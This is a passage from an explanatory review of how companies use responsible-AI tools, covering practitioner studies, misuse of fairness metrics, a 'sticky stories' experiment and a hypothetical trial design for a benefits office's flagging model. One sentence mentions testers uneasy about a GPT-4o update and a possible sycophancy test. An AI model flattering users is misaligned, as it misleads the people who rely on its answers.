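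The two studies also labelled tools differently. Kuehnert and colleagues assigned each tool to the stages it addresses, so a model card counts under statistical modelling even if a customer reads it after release. Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without checking them. Both found few tools for deciding what to build, and their different methods make that finding more credible. A low count doesn't necessarily mean a stage is badly served, since one good monitoring tool may be enough for most offices.

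### What teams say they do and what their code records

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practice published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and some who found a bias did so by chance. In studies published since 2023, many participants describe in-house procedures for fairness testing and regular use of toolkits such as Fairlearn. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also felt that their field was taking AI ethics more seriously.

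The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that people doing this work lack the necessary expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Over 100 describe tools and guidelines as too general for the work. Practitioners who must fit an evaluation into a product team's schedule say they can often check for bias only superficially, and start-ups have even more trouble finding the time.

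The evidence for both the progress and the obstacles comes mostly from what people told researchers. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and hardly any were experiments. People who agree to an hour's interview about responsible AI probably care more about it than those who decline. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Most of the papers concerned predictive models, so the findings may not apply to a company building language models.

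Nirujan and colleagues describe two studies that examined program code instead of asking people for their opinions. In one, Foalem and colleagues looked at 85 open-source projects that use libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation, including Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The developers mostly logged technical information, such as training metrics and system performance. They rarely logged fairness measures, results for subgroups or privacy settings, even though they had already chosen to install the relevant tools.

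Zampetti and colleagues found that developers of 53,925 open-source projects were much more likely to use lightweight experiment trackers than tools for detecting drift or validating a model after release. Nirujan and colleagues explain that experiment trackers are useful straight away, while the other tools may require developers to restructure their pipeline. Part of the difference may simply be that many open-source projects are probably exercises or research code that nobody puts into service, so they have nothing to monitor. Neither study shows what companies do in their private code.

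The interviews and the code may be consistent. A developer at the benefits office might run Fairlearn in a notebook, see that recall is acceptable in all four languages, and close the notebook without saving the result. She would truthfully tell an interviewer that she tests for fairness. But if recall in one language fell six months later, nobody could look up the earlier result to see when the problem began.

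### How people misuse the tools

Several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found practitioners using tools in ways that defeat their purpose. In one, people who considered sex a sensitive attribute tried to prevent bias by removing that column from the data. This often fails because other columns can act as proxies for the one removed. If the benefits office deleted the language column, its model could still infer an applicant's language group from their postcode, and the office would find it harder to calculate recall for each language.

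In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked measures to justify the model. Suppose an unfair model has a 20% chance of looking acceptable on any one measure. With ten independent measures, the chance that it looks acceptable on at least one is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Real measures overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but anyone who chooses a measure after seeing the results can make a bad model look good. The office avoids this by choosing recall, with a 90% minimum, before testing.

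Interpretability tools can mislead people who are trying to be careful. Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists who trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Studies published between 2023 and 2025 found similar mistakes. These studies don't show how often practitioners misuse the tools, because most are small and were designed to find out what goes wrong.

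### Few tests of long-term use

Few of the 44 studies Nirujan and colleagues reviewed show that a drift monitor, release gate or other mechanism for models in production worked over a long period of real use. Evidence that a monitor detects drift within seconds doesn't show whether anyone responds to the alarm or whether the response helps. Leest and colleagues found that teams may even disable a monitor that raises too many useless alarms.

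The studies also leave out much of the work on data. By the review's count, 30 deal with monitoring and only one deals with labelling, even though every recall figure depends on it.

The low agreement between the two reviewers suggests that the selection of these 44 studies was uncertain. They read 455 papers from the database search in full and kept 29, and found the other 15 through citations and conference programmes. If each reviewer had initially picked 29 of the 455, their kappa of 0.28 would mean that only about nine papers were on both lists. This uncertainty affects the exact counts more than the general finding. Deng and colleagues, who reviewed a largely different literature, also call for longer studies of how tools perform in real organisations.

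Companies may have better evidence that they haven't published. A bank that has run a drift monitor for five years knows how many alarms were useful, but it has little reason to describe its failures in a journal.

### An experiment with developers who see no problem

People who volunteer to test a responsible AI tool usually care about the subject already. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tried to reach people who don't. They began by observing about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had prepared templates, training and personal coaching, but most data scientists did the minimum. One skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation. Another, asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. One team filled in the forms after finishing the work, just to show clients that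 it had complied.

Nahar and colleagues thought that these developers had stopped paying attention to familiar news stories about race and gender bias. They built a program that uses a language model to write what they call sticky stories, short accounts of surprising and severe harm that the developer's own system might cause. In one example, a program that schedules lift repairs keeps putting off repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

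They then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each person looked for possible harms from their own project, using two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment guide. Everyone did the first section without stories. For the second, some saw sticky stories and others saw ordinary stories that a language model wrote from a simple prompt.

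| Average per person | Group with ordinary stories | Group with sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The group with sticky stories spent three times as long on the second section as on the first. That ratio slightly exaggerates the effect, because this group had been faster than the other from the start. On the second section alone, the group with sticky stories took twice as long as the other group. The difference is large for such a small study, and it remained when Nahar and colleagues adjusted for the time each person had spent on the first section. The fixed order of the tasks doesn't explain it either,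 since both groups saw their stories second.

It is less clear how useful the extra minutes were. They include reading time, and one participant asked for three additional stories and spent 31 minutes on the section. Participants also thought aloud with a researcher present, which may have made them more thorough than they would be alone. Nahar and colleagues counted categories of harm but did not measure how likely or serious the harms were. In a separate evaluation, 89% of the sticky stories were relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. Some sticky stories were also too dramatic to be believable, so a developer could easily spend ten minutes trying to prevent a harm that would never happen.

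Still, some participants seem to have learned something about their systems. One first said that stereotyping didn't apply to his project, then recognised his wife's country in a story and added several harms. The five participants who already championed responsible AI behaved much the same with either kind of story. If that holds more widely, studying only enthusiasts can't show whether a tool would engage anyone else.

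Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as stricter labelling or more varied data, while the three from the other group reported few changes. The replies are encouraging but anecdotal, since people who had done nothing were probably less likely to reply and nobody inspected the systems.

### False assurance or grounds to object

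Kuehnert and colleagues warn that without proper validation, people may misuse tools and gain a false sense of assurance. At the benefits office, a manager who reads "fairness test passed" might cancel the daily check of unflagged applications, leaving the office worse off than if nobody had run the test, because that check was the only way to find the people the model misses.

Legal scholars have described a similar pattern outside AI. Edelman, cited by Deng and colleagues, found that US employers responded to laws against discrimination by setting up formal procedures. Courts came to treat these procedures as evidence of good conduct, even where the employers' practices hadn't changed. Waldman later found the same pattern in privacy law. Deng and colleagues suspect that it is starting to appear in responsible AI, and the team that filled in its forms for clients after finishing the work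 fits their description.

Developers can also be overconfident without using any tool. The data scientist who said that her project had no concerns hadn't looked for any. Guides and checklists can prompt people to look, and practitioners in one study said that Google's *People + AI Guidebook* helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked. DocML's prompts for model cards rely on the same effect.

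A recorded result can also help someone who wants to object. Practitioners often cite legal risk when they ask managers for more time, because a manager can dismiss a personal worry more easily than a legal duty. The testers who felt uneasy about OpenAI's GPT-4o update would have had a stronger case if the model had failed an agreed test for sycophancy.

But a passing result also strengthens the case against someone who raises a concern. A caseworker who says that the model misses very short applications, for example, may be told that it has already passed its tests in every language. A failing result helps only if someone is required to respond to it. Deng and colleagues report that internal review boards for AI are rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

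Tools seem more likely to inform the people who run them than those who see only the outcome, who are more likely to be misled. A developer who calculates recall for each language knows that one group had only 50 urgent cases, while the director sees a green tick and a client may see only a certificate. This difference is a plausible reading of the evidence, but no study reviewed here has measured whether a tool makes people overconfident. The office could reduce the risk of misleading people by reporting the number of cases and the untested groups alongside every result.

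### What a convincing trial would measure

A hypothetical trial could involve 40 benefits offices that all plan to introduce a flagging model. Researchers would choose 20 at random to receive a set of tools, with training and a rule that a named manager must answer every failed check. The other 20 would receive the same number of extra staff hours to spend as they like. Without those hours, an improvement in the first group might come from the extra staff time rather than the tools.

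The main outcome should measure the model's purpose directly, as the share of urgent applications that staff see within one working day. Caseworkers from elsewhere would read 1,000 randomly chosen applications from each office and decide which were urgent, without knowing whether the office had the tools or what its model had flagged. At the usual rate, about 100 applications per office would be urgent, or 2,000 in each group.

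Cases from the same office resemble one another, so 2,000 of them give less information than 2,000 independent cases. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases per office and $\rho$ measures how similar cases within an office are. If $\rho$ is 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, and each group's 2,000 cases give about as much information as 670 independent cases. If the tools cut the share of urgent applications that staff see too late from 10% to 6%, the trial would have roughly a three in four chance of detecting the drop. The chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 8% would be only about one in four. Adding offices would help much more than reading more applications from the same offices.

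The researchers would also need to know why the tools worked or didn't. They could check usage logs to see whether staff ran them, and test whether staff use them correctly by asking every office to find a fault planted in a practice model. Records of delayed releases, corrected labels and answered objections would show whether the findings changed anything. If the offices with tools did no better, these measures would show whether staff had left the tools unused or used them properly to no effect.

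Researchers could measure false assurance directly by asking each manager, before anyone sees the results, what share of urgent applications the model catches. If managers with the tools guess 97% and those without guess 93%, but the model actually catches 92% in both groups, the tools have made managers more confident without improving the service.

The trial should last at least a year, because staff may lose interest in a new tool and offices will retrain their models. It should also record how long ordinary applicants wait, since an office can speed up urgent cases by making everyone else wait longer. If a law will require the tools everywhere, the government could introduce them to different places in random order, at different times, and compare offices that have them with offices that don't yet.

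Even a trial of this size would miss very rare failures. If each office receives 300 applications a day, 250 days a year, the 40 offices handle three million a year. A disastrous error that affects one application in 100,000 would happen about 30 times a year, but the sample of 40,000 would probably contain none. To test whether tools prevent such errors, researchers would have to plant faults and see who catches them.
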